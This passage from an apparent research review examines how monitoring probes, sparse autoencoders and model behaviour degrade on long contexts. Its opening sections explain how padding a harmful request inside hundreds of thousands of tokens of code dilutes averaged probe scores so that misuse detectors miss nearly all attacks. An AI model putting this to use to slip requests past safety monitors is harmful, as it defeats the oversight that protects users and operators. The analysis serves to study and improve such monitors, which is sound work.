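| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
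|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35 | 0.0 | 1.88 | 43.97 |
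| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 82.14 |

Training on long prompts nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The windowed probe did nearly as well with no long prompts in its training data.

Small differences between the best probes mean little. Most of the probes' percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the windowed probe would have missed seven. The 1.34 per cent for the probe trained on long prompts isn't consistent with that total, so it may come from a different selection of attacks. The long attacks also used different requests from the short ones, so the comparison between lengths isn't exact. These limitations could not explain a rise from 13.69 to 99.13 per cent. The long attacks were still recognisable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash itself missed only 6.06 per cent of them when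 prompted to classify the text.

### Dilution by averaging

Averaging over the many tokens in a long prompt would cause the misses even if the hidden states hadn't shifted. Kramár and colleagues describe the change from short to long prompts as a distribution shift, which is true of the prompts but doesn't establish that a shift in the hidden states caused the misses.

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when the average score of its tokens is above 0. Each token of a harmful 100-token request scores 3, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 3, so the probe flags it. If the same request is placed in code to make a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9996, compared with −1 for harmless code. The probe then misses the request, even though the request's activations haven't changed.

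Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because dilution worsens the ranking of prompts as well as shifting their scores. If the tokens' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 900,000 of them still varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.0011. That is more than twice the difference the request makes, so the AUROC would be about 0.62. Real documents also differ in topic, which would bring the AUROC closer to 0.5.

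An attention probe can resist dilution by giving relevant tokens more weight, but this becomes less effective as the input grows. If each of the request's 100 tokens has an attention score 8 higher than the other tokens, together they receive 99.7 per cent of the weight when there are 900 other tokens, but only 25 per cent when there are 899,900.

The placement of the requests gives stronger evidence for dilution than this arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put some requests at the start of the prompt, before the code. A token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so these requests should have produced the same activations as in a short prompt with the same opening, provided that Gemini's position method doesn't change with input length. The averaging probe missed 99.13 per cent of long attacks, so it must have missed nearly all of these requests unless they were a tiny share of the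 test. If they made up a third of the test, the attention probe missed at least 64 per cent of them. A shift in the requests' activations can't explain those misses.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe that used a running average. They trained it like the averaging probe, but in use it scored each prompt by the highest value of an average that gave the current token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. It missed 1.73 per cent of long attacks, compared with 99.13 per cent for the averaging probe, so a direction learned on short prompts still picked out something in almost all of them. Some of those alarms may have come from the code instead of the request, because the researchers chose repositories related to each request, and code related to a cyberattack may itself score highly. On harmless long prompts, whose code was related to ordinary programming questions,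 the probe gave false alarms 13.55 per cent of the time.

Dilution can also make a probe harder to train. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) detected false statements from the hidden states of a model's answers. Their detector computes many features for each token and keeps each feature's maximum over the answer. They prove that averaging instead weakens the training signal from answers that contain a false statement. If only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens carry evidence, the squared gradient is smaller under averaging than under the maximum, by a factor that grows at least as fast as $(T/s)^2$.

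### False alarms from the highest token

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each of $n$ tokens exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For $p$ equal to one in a million, this probability is 0.2 per cent at 2,000 tokens and 59 per cent at 900,000. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which they are not in real text. Gao points out that without this assumption the probability can be anywhere between $p$ and $np$, or between 0.0001 and 90 per cent at 900,000 tokens.

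These extra chances could account for the false alarms that Kramár and colleagues found. Their 20-head maximum probe gave false alarms on 1.12 per cent of short harmless prompts and 82.14 per cent of long ones. If the short prompts averaged 1,000 tokens and all tokens were independent, the formula would predict false alarms on more than 99.9 per cent of prompts with 900,000 tokens. Correlation between tokens' scores could explain why the observed rate is lower, so the activations need not have shifted. But the number of tokens can't fully explain the differences between probes, since a similar maximum probe with ten heads gave false alarms on only 7.76 per cent of long prompts.

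A higher threshold can correct much of this. If scores are independent and normally distributed, keeping the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent requires a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the mean at 1,000 tokens and 5.6 at 900,000. If the scores have heavier tails, the threshold has to rise further. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector that checks a document for malicious instructions window by window and flags it if any window exceeds the threshold. As documents grew from 6 windows to 52, false alarms rose from 6.4 to 58.4 per cent, but the AUROC barely changed, from 1.0000 to 0.9997, so the threshold needed to rise.

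Averaging probe scores over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the effect of isolated spikes. The average of ten independent scores varies about a third as much as a single score. A high-scoring request longer than ten tokens can still fill a whole window, so that window's average stays high. This is probably why Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe had few false positives and few false negatives.

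Scores for individual tokens would show how much changes in the activations contribute to these failures. For missed attacks, a researcher can place the same request after a short and a long stretch of code and compare the scores of the request's own tokens. If the scores stay the same, averaging caused the miss, and if they fall, the hidden states shifted along $w$. For false alarms, the researcher can place the same harmless files near the start and near the end of a prompt and compare the share of their tokens above the threshold. If the share is constant, the extra alarms come from the number of tokens, and if it rises, the activations have changed. Kramár and colleagues report only error rates for whole prompts, so their results show that the probes failed but not whether shifted activations contributed.

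### SAE reconstruction beyond the training length

An SAE reconstructs each token's activations separately, so averaging can't explain a rise in its error. An early forum experiment tested GPT-2 small on texts of 1,024 tokens, using SAEs trained on contexts of 128 tokens. The reconstruction error and the number of active features rose steeply after the 128th token, especially in the early layers. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also made its predictions worse at those positions. The average size of the activations hardly changed with position, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

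GPT-2 is an extreme case, because position accounts for far more of its hidden states than of Llama 2's, and every position past 128 has a learned position vector that was absent from the SAEs' training data.

SAEs degraded much less on a newer model with RoPE. He et al. trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 tokens per document and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction loss was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The loss had almost levelled off by that point.

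Length may account for only part of the 12 per cent. The long documents came from a benchmark for long texts instead of the SAEs' training corpus, so they differed from the training documents in kind as well as length. The loss in the residual stream also rises with position even at ordinary lengths, as in the *Gemma Scope* results. *Gemma Scope* also reports that the loss was nearly flat after 100 tokens for attention outputs and peaked around the tenth token for the outputs of feed-forward networks. A fairer baseline would be the last few hundred positions within the SAEs' training length, on documents of the same kind.

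*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that later tokens are harder to reconstruct because their hidden states contain more features. It also reports that the first token of a text is very easy to reconstruct relative to its size, but that at layers where its activation is very large, replacing it with its reconstruction damages the model's predictions more than replacing other tokens does. Because a low reconstruction error can be misleading in this way, a study of long inputs should also measure the model's loss when it runs on reconstructed activations.

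A dominant principal component can also hide an SAE's errors. Delisle and Tan found an SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance of its input but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. That component accounts for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in some models, so errors outside it barely affect the total variance explained. They avoid the problem by removing the component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. For an existing SAE, a researcher can compute the error outside the component at each length, as Delisle and Tan did for Pythia-160M.

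A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations accurately without learning meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. One common design explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the features. So even if reconstruction error holds steady out to 100,000 tokens, a feature labelled "legal language" may no longer respond to legal language there.

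*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trained an SAE on the average hidden state of each conversation turn, then applied it to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training example. The features that activated still described the documents' main subjects, more reliably than those of an ordinary SAE. The evidence is a set of selected examples, without a score. The test also favors averaging, which preserves a subject that runs through a whole document but would lose a harmful request of 100 tokens.

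### Concept directions that reverse

Probes can also become misleading in conversations of ordinary length. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for factual accuracy on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained the probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the hidden state at the answer. They included training examples in which the model had agreed to say the opposite of the truth, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was about to give.

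They then asked new questions at different points in a conversation and measured the margin

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ the false one. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall.

In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative within a few turns for questions about the model's own experience. A negative margin means the probe rated the answers labelled false as more factual. The same happened with questions about chakras in a conversation where the model ended up claiming to be a god. The chakra result is more convincing because the true answers are less open to dispute. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had a similar effect, while text presented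 as a science-fiction story had a much weaker one.

The hidden states for true and false answers must have moved differently to produce this reversal. A uniform shift would add the same amount $w \cdot \delta$ to both answers' scores and cancel in the margin. The average shift along $w$ could be zero even if the ranking reversed completely, and changing the threshold would not correct the ranking. To detect such a reversal, a researcher needs labelled questions on the subject of the conversation, because the general questions did not reveal it.

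Whether the probe failed depends on what it is used for. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. If so, the probe might accurately reflect what counts as true within that role, but it would be unsafe as a test of whether the model's statements are factually true.

### Right in the probe, wrong in the answer

Conversely, a probe can recover the right information while the model gives a wrong answer. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. A linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at the best layer, could identify the position of the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly. But they acknowledge that encoding the answer's position is different from being able to state the answer.

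In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied dialogues in which a user states a preference, such as a diet, and later changes it, sometimes repeatedly. Models often answer with an outdated preference. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state at the answer position to choose the current preference from 21 candidates, and tested it on held-out dialogues.

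When the models answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent. After adjustment for prompt length, the probe's scores were only about 7 per cent lower on these errors than on correct answers, so a high score is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly.

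The difference between right and wrong answers was clearer in the attention weights. Guo and colleagues measured how much of Qwen's attention to old and current values went to the old ones. After adjustment for length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered with an old value. They also took prompts that Qwen had failed and replaced some of its internal states with those from matched prompts where it had succeeded. Replacing late hidden states restored 78.1 per cent of the gap in score between the current and the old answer, while replacing earlier ones restored none of it. The model seems to select the wrong value late, while the right one is still available.

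The latest models fail in a similar way on harder tasks. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's other responses hit the output limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the current contents of every slot. Nobody outside the companies can probe these models, so it is unknown whether their activations contained the right answers.

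In the simpler tasks, larger models, including GPT-4o, failed on some prompts with 64 outdated values but correctly answered every prompt of the same length that contained no updates, so length alone did not cause the errors. A shift measure that mainly reflected the number of tokens would give both sets of prompts similar values and miss the difference that led to the errors.

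## When the model's own behaviour fails

A language model can collapse past its trained context length, and its predictions then become nearly useless within a few hundred tokens. Within the trained length, its text stays fluent, but its answers often become less accurate as the input grows. To give useful warning, a measure of activation shift would have to depart from its within-length baseline before errors begin, and predict them better than the token count does. This is hard for a collapse because an unmodified model usually fails soon after its trained length, so the token count already predicts the failure well.

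### Attention entropy in models without position encoding

A model without position encoding has no rotation angles, so unfamiliar angles can't explain its failures. It can still infer some order, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* compares such a model with one that uses RoPE. Both have 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on 2,048-token sequences. Perplexity stayed low until about 10 per cent past that length with RoPE, and until about 20 per cent past it without position encoding. On books, both models had a perplexity of about 14.5 at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it was 491 with RoPE and 327 without position encoding.

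In both models, average attention entropy began to rise sharply at nearly the same context length as the loss. This is a correlation, and entropy gave no advance warning. A rule that used only the training length would have predicted the collapse about as well.

The researchers then multiplied every attention score by a constant, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. In the model without position encoding, a factor of 1.2 delayed the rise in entropy and lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 327 to 16. Longer texts needed larger factors, which worsened predictions on shorter texts. A factor of 1.8 gave a perplexity of 69 at 8,192 tokens but raised perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 14.6 to 30.4.

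Giving each of the 704 heads its own factor worked better. The researchers learned these factors from a small amount of text and left all the other weights unchanged. With factors tuned for 8K tokens, perplexity was 21.1 at 8,192 tokens and 15.7 at 2,048.

These interventions changed the loss without changing the context length, so they are good evidence that diffuse attention contributes to this model's collapse. However, average entropy is a poor measure of that collapse, because the model predicted better with separately tuned heads than with uniformly scaled ones, even though the separately tuned heads had higher average entropy.

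Scaling also failed for the RoPE model, which still collapsed. Factors from 0.8 to 1.4 barely changed the length at which its entropy began to rise. Raising RoPE's base prevented the sharp rise in both entropy and loss. Rising entropy in a RoPE model may therefore be caused largely by unfamiliar distances, which is consistent with the separate tests of LM-Infinite's components.

### Positional vectors outside the trained range

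Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, looked for the cause in the hidden states. They averaged these at each position over about 32,000 texts and called each average a positional vector. It equals the sum of Song and Zhong's global mean and position part. They trained six variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on sequences of 8,192.

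Of the six variants, only two kept their perplexity stable, and their positional vectors past 2,048 tokens stayed close to those from the trained range. In the other four, the vectors changed rapidly and predictions deteriorated. Token count can't explain the difference, because all six had the same training and test lengths. But the vectors and the perplexity both changed soon after 2,048 tokens, so this comparison doesn't show that the vectors can give early warning of the failure.

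The design of one of the stable variants explains its stability. It had no position encoding, and each layer let a token attend only to an 80-token window, so information could travel about 80 tokens per layer, or 1,760 tokens over 22 layers. Beyond that distance, every position has the same positional vector, which already occurred in training. A variant with a 512-token window can carry information more than 11,000 tokens. Its positional vectors kept changing, and its perplexity on books rose from 12.9 at 2K tokens to 714 at 4K.

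Dong and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly, in the variant with full attention and no position encoding. They stretched the positional vectors from the first 2,048 positions over a longer range and inserted them at one early layer:

$$\hat h_t = h_t - p_t + \alpha \hat p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's own positional vector, $\hat p_t$ is the stretched one, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier slightly above 1. The first four tokens kept their original vectors. Perplexity at 4K fell from over 1,000 to 15.6, against 11.9 for the unmodified model at 2K. The text and the weights were the same, so the positional part of the hidden states must be a cause of the model's failure at 4K. The remedy worked less well at 8K, where perplexity was 73.8, and Dong and colleagues chose its settings partly by perplexity.

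Their results also help explain why scaling attention works. When they scaled only the scores between the first few tokens and the rest, perplexity on general text at 4,096 tokens was 9.8, compared with 9.0 when they scaled every score. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restoring positional information that spreads from the first tokens. At 8,192 tokens, however, perplexity was 32.8 with the restricted scaling and 17.9 with full scaling, so restoring that information can't be the whole explanation.

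Among three remedies compared at 8,192 tokens, those that kept positional vectors more similar to the trained ones had smaller increases in perplexity. The average similarities were 0.96, 0.94 and 0.91, and perplexity was 0.8, 10.3 and 25.3 higher, respectively, than at the trained length. A predictor based only on length could not have ranked the remedies, but these are only three cases from two models.

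### Hidden values that cross a threshold

In *Mesa-Extrapolation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked individual coordinates of the hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They recorded the value of each selected coordinate at the 4K training length and treated it as a sign of failure if the coordinate later crossed that value. The values changed little with position in the first layer and much more in the second.

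They applied this rule to two ways of extending the context. The value crossed its threshold at about 12K tokens with Dynamic-NTK, which raises RoPE's base as the input grows, but did not cross it with ReRoPE, which caps the distances between tokens. Their later tests of the model's output agreed with both predictions.

For the unmodified model, the threshold adds no information beyond the token count, because the training length defines it. The extended versions are a fairer test, since the training length alone would not have predicted a failure at 12K. But this evidence is correlational and comes from only two cases. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates per layer, so some would cross the threshold near the failure length by chance. A stronger test would choose the coordinates using some extension methods, then use them to predict the lengths at which other methods fail.

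Ma and colleagues assume that crossing a threshold means failure. They then prove that some set of weights makes a coordinate cross it at the maximum length, but trained models need not have such weights. The paper's theorems therefore don't show that trained models fail this way.

### Retrieval errors where entropy is high

Zhong and colleagues extended Llama-2-7B by raising RoPE's base, which kept perplexity low up to 128K tokens. But when they asked the model to find one sentence hidden in a document, it began to make errors as the documents got longer, and at extreme lengths it failed almost every test.

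Zhong and colleagues averaged the attention entropy while the model wrote its answer, for each document length and position of the hidden sentence. Errors often coincided with high entropy, even among documents of the same length, so a predictor based only on length would have missed the pattern. They report no statistic for its strength. Because they measured entropy during the answer, it can't serve as an early warning, and diffuse attention may be a result of failing to find the sentence.

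They also fine-tuned the model on either 4K or 32K sequences, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer sequences lowered entropy and reduced errors, while training on the shorter ones barely changed entropy. Training changed much more than entropy, so this doesn't establish that lower entropy caused the reduction in errors.

### Losing accuracy despite perfect retrieval

A model can reproduce the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tests this with prompts that contain the evidence, then filler, then the question. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With essays as filler extending the prompts to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems was 24.2 per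 cent lower than without filler.

Whitespace also reduced accuracy, though usually less than essays did. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, Llama lost 48 points on a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. Mistral-7B lost 30 points on school mathematics problems.

The researchers then masked the filler, so that no token could attend to it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
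|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Because masked tokens get an attention weight of zero, the softmax divides attention among the same tokens as in the short prompt. Masking did not fully restore accuracy, so the number of attended tokens cannot be the only cause of the loss. The distance between the evidence and the question still grew, which changes the attention scores under RoPE.

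Another experiment put whitespace before the evidence, which kept the distance between the evidence and the question constant. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, so this distance can't be the sole cause either. The whitespace wasn't masked, so the models had more tokens to attend to.

The masked results may exaggerate the effect of distance in ordinary text because, as Liu argued, masking leaves an unnatural gap between positions. On the programming task, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible whitespace, which fits this explanation.

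Shortening the context recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers asked Mistral to recite the evidence, then gave it a new prompt containing only the recited evidence and the question. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. Larger models were less affected by whitespace, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly at 30,000 tokens.

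The study did not measure activations, so it does not show which shift measure would have changed first. A measure that responds only to the number of visible tokens would have missed the failures on masked prompts.

### Copying within and beyond the trained length

Copying a string is simple enough to separate the effect of length from that of content. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols, using only two distinct symbols. These lengths are well within the models' context windows. All three made many errors, and their accuracy often fell well below 50 per cent on longer strings.

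In another test, Wen and colleagues made strings, each 1,000 symbols long, by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and flipping some symbols at random. The more exact repetitions remained, the less often the models copied the string correctly. Wen and colleagues suggest that models find an earlier passage resembling the latest symbols and copy what came next, which fails when many passages match. A predictor based only on length would give all these strings the same risk. A general measure of shift could also miss the problem if the hidden states look ordinary but attention is split among several passages.

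Small models in the same study worked far beyond their training length. Wen and colleagues used a version of RoPE that gives each token a row number and a column number. With the original string on one row and the copy on the next, the right symbol is always at the same column offset. Under ordinary RoPE, the distance to that symbol depends on the length of the string, so longer strings require distances the model did not see in training.

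One-layer models copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length, and 12-layer models at up to 100 times. A model can therefore still succeed on inputs longer than those in training if the task relies on offsets seen in training. These models were trained specifically on copying, so the result may not carry over to general language use.

### Errors hidden by a stable average

Average accuracy can hide large changes on individual questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), the researchers put 10,000 tokens of invented words before exam questions. They repeated this with ten different contexts and sampled 20 answers per question both with and without added text. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the probability of answering question $i$ correctly, their measure of instability is

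$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Taking absolute values keeps gains on some questions from cancelling losses on others. Sampling noise also produces apparent changes, so the researchers estimated its size from answers given without the added text and subtracted it.

GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points. Its instability was 4.6 points. Mistral Large 3's average accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 3.0 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2 points.

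Token count can't identify the affected questions, because the contexts all had about the same length. The questions' wording alone can't identify them either, because the changes in different models were uncorrelated on MMLU-Pro. Activations are therefore a sensible place to look for a predictor. The affected questions also differed between short and long contexts. In GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

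A model's uncertainty before the text was added weakly predicted the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues measured this uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability of a correct answer without added text. When they used separate samples for the uncertainty and the change, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Researchers should compare any shift measure with this simple predictor as well as with length, and could do so on open models such as Qwen3.5-9B, which the study also found to be unstable.

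### Movement from turn to turn

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, tested whether hidden states can predict failure during a conversation. They recorded one middle-layer hidden state $h_t$ at the end of each user message and computed the cosine between consecutive steps:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t-1}\|}, \qquad v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

They call this temporal curvature. It is 1 when the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction and −1 when it reverses. At each turn, they also computed the variance of all the states so far, then fitted a line to these values. The slope of this line, the variance slope, measures how quickly the variance grew.

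Curvature can be negative even when nothing is wrong. If high-dimensional states vary independently around a fixed point, $\kappa_t$ averages about −0.5 and the expected variance slope is zero. If instead each step is independent of the previous one, $\kappa_t$ averages zero and the variance grows.

Liang and colleagues compared successful and failed conversations in six combinations of model and task. Mean curvature was between 0.03 and 0.15 lower in the failures. The variance slope was also lower, though not significantly so for either model on airline tasks. Successful conversations thus spread out more, so treating greater movement as a warning sign could be misleading.

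Failed conversations were also longer, because they contained more retries and delays. Taking one state per turn and comparing conversations at the same turn removes part of this confound, but the number of tokens can still differ. A fair test would also compare curvature with a predictor that uses only length.

Liang and colleagues then used the signals to decide when a model should reason at length before acting. On simulated airline and shop tasks, they report a success rate of 39.6 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for a model that never reasoned at length and 35.3 per cent for one that did so on every turn. Their method also made the model reason on the first two turns, which on its own gives an average of 34.9 per cent.

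The 39.6 per cent success rate uses the better signal for each combination of model and task. Curvature alone, with a threshold chosen separately for each combination, gives 39.4 per cent, about 4.5 points more than reasoning on the first two turns. Failed conversations had lower variance slopes, but the variance-slope trigger started reasoning when the slope was high, and success still averaged 38.1 per cent. The gains therefore don't establish that the signals detected failures. A control that triggered reasoning equally often, but at random turns, would help to separate the effect of the signals from that of extra reasoning.

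### Four measures on the same prompts

*Shadows in the Attention* tracks four measures alongside errors in six models as their prompts grow over 15 rounds. When the added text was irrelevant, cosine distance from the original hidden state fell between the first and last rounds in four models. The reported error rate rose to 100 per cent in all six.

Entropy rose in all six models. By the last round, relevant text had raised it more than irrelevant text in every model, even though the error rate was lower with relevant text, at 90 to 92 per cent.

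The other two measures were the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention patterns and the correlation between their rankings of positions. Both seem to reflect length almost entirely. By the last round, the divergence was between 0.691 and 0.692 in every model, just below its maximum of 0.693. The rank correlations of the two Llama models matched to four decimal places at every reported round, as did those of the two Qwen models. The models in each pair split text into tokens the same way, so their prompts were equally long. The shorter attention patterns were also padded with near-zero values before comparison, which probably made the results depend on length.

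The error rates are doubtful. From round 7 onward, the average similarity between the scored text and the reference answers was identical in all six models, at 0.8228 for relevant context and 0.8119 for irrelevant context. Six models are unlikely to produce identical averages, so the scored text may have included the prompt. The study is therefore weak evidence for ranking the measures.

### Comparing the measures

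The table includes token count as the baseline that the other measures have to beat.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Evidence that it predicts failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Length, including passing the trained limit | Differences between texts of equal length | Good for collapse in unmodified models; weak in Liu's retrieval tests |
| Coverage of rotation angles | Angles that training did not cover | Content and the number of competing tokens | Wu, Gu and colleagues found a small benefit from lower disturbance at one length, but the relation reversed across lengths |
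| Attention entropy | Attention spreading over more tokens | Attention moving to the wrong tokens | Rises together with loss; Zhong and colleagues link it to retrieval errors at fixed length; scaling helps models without position encoding |
| Attention to the answer | Relevant text losing attention | Errors made after retrieval; requires knowing where the answer is | Predicted loss better than length in Liu's tests, including at fixed length |
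| Variance of attention outputs | Outputs becoming more alike | Which information has been lost | Correcting the overall spread recovered about a tenth of the loss in a toy model |
| Positional vectors | Average movement with position | Effects that differ between texts | Replacing them largely reversed a collapse in tests by Dong and colleagues |
| Individual hidden values | A selected coordinate leaving its usual range | Changes in other coordinates | Two correct predictions by Ma and colleagues, using selected coordinates |
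| Cosine distance from the short-context state | A change in direction | Whether the change matters for the task | Often fell as errors rose in *Shadows in the Attention*; ranked treatments poorly in the padding study |
| Mahalanobis distance | States far from the reference mean for their direction | Contraction, if only large distances count; separate clusters | Apparently untested as context grows; weak at finding bad translations under a change of domain |
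| Kernel distances and classifiers | Many kinds of difference between samples | Whether a difference is harmful | Mixed results for hallucinations; no direct test on long contexts |
| Overlap of principal subspaces | Variation along new directions | Shifts in the mean and uniform changes of scale | No direct test on long-context failure |
| Effective rank and participation ratio | Variation spreading over more or fewer directions | Rotation, shifts in the mean and uniform changes of scale | Better performance went with higher values in one study and lower values in another |
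| Sparsity of the final state | Magnitude concentrated in few coordinates | Changes in middle layers; whether the cause is difficulty or unfamiliarity | Strong for group averages, weak for single texts |
| Shift along a probe's direction | Movement of the probe's average score | Reversed rankings and failures of the model itself | Follows from the mathematics for a linear probe with a fixed threshold |
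| Curvature and variance slope | Changes in movement between turns | Failures before the third turn | Differed between successes and failures for Liang and colleagues, without a comparison against length alone |
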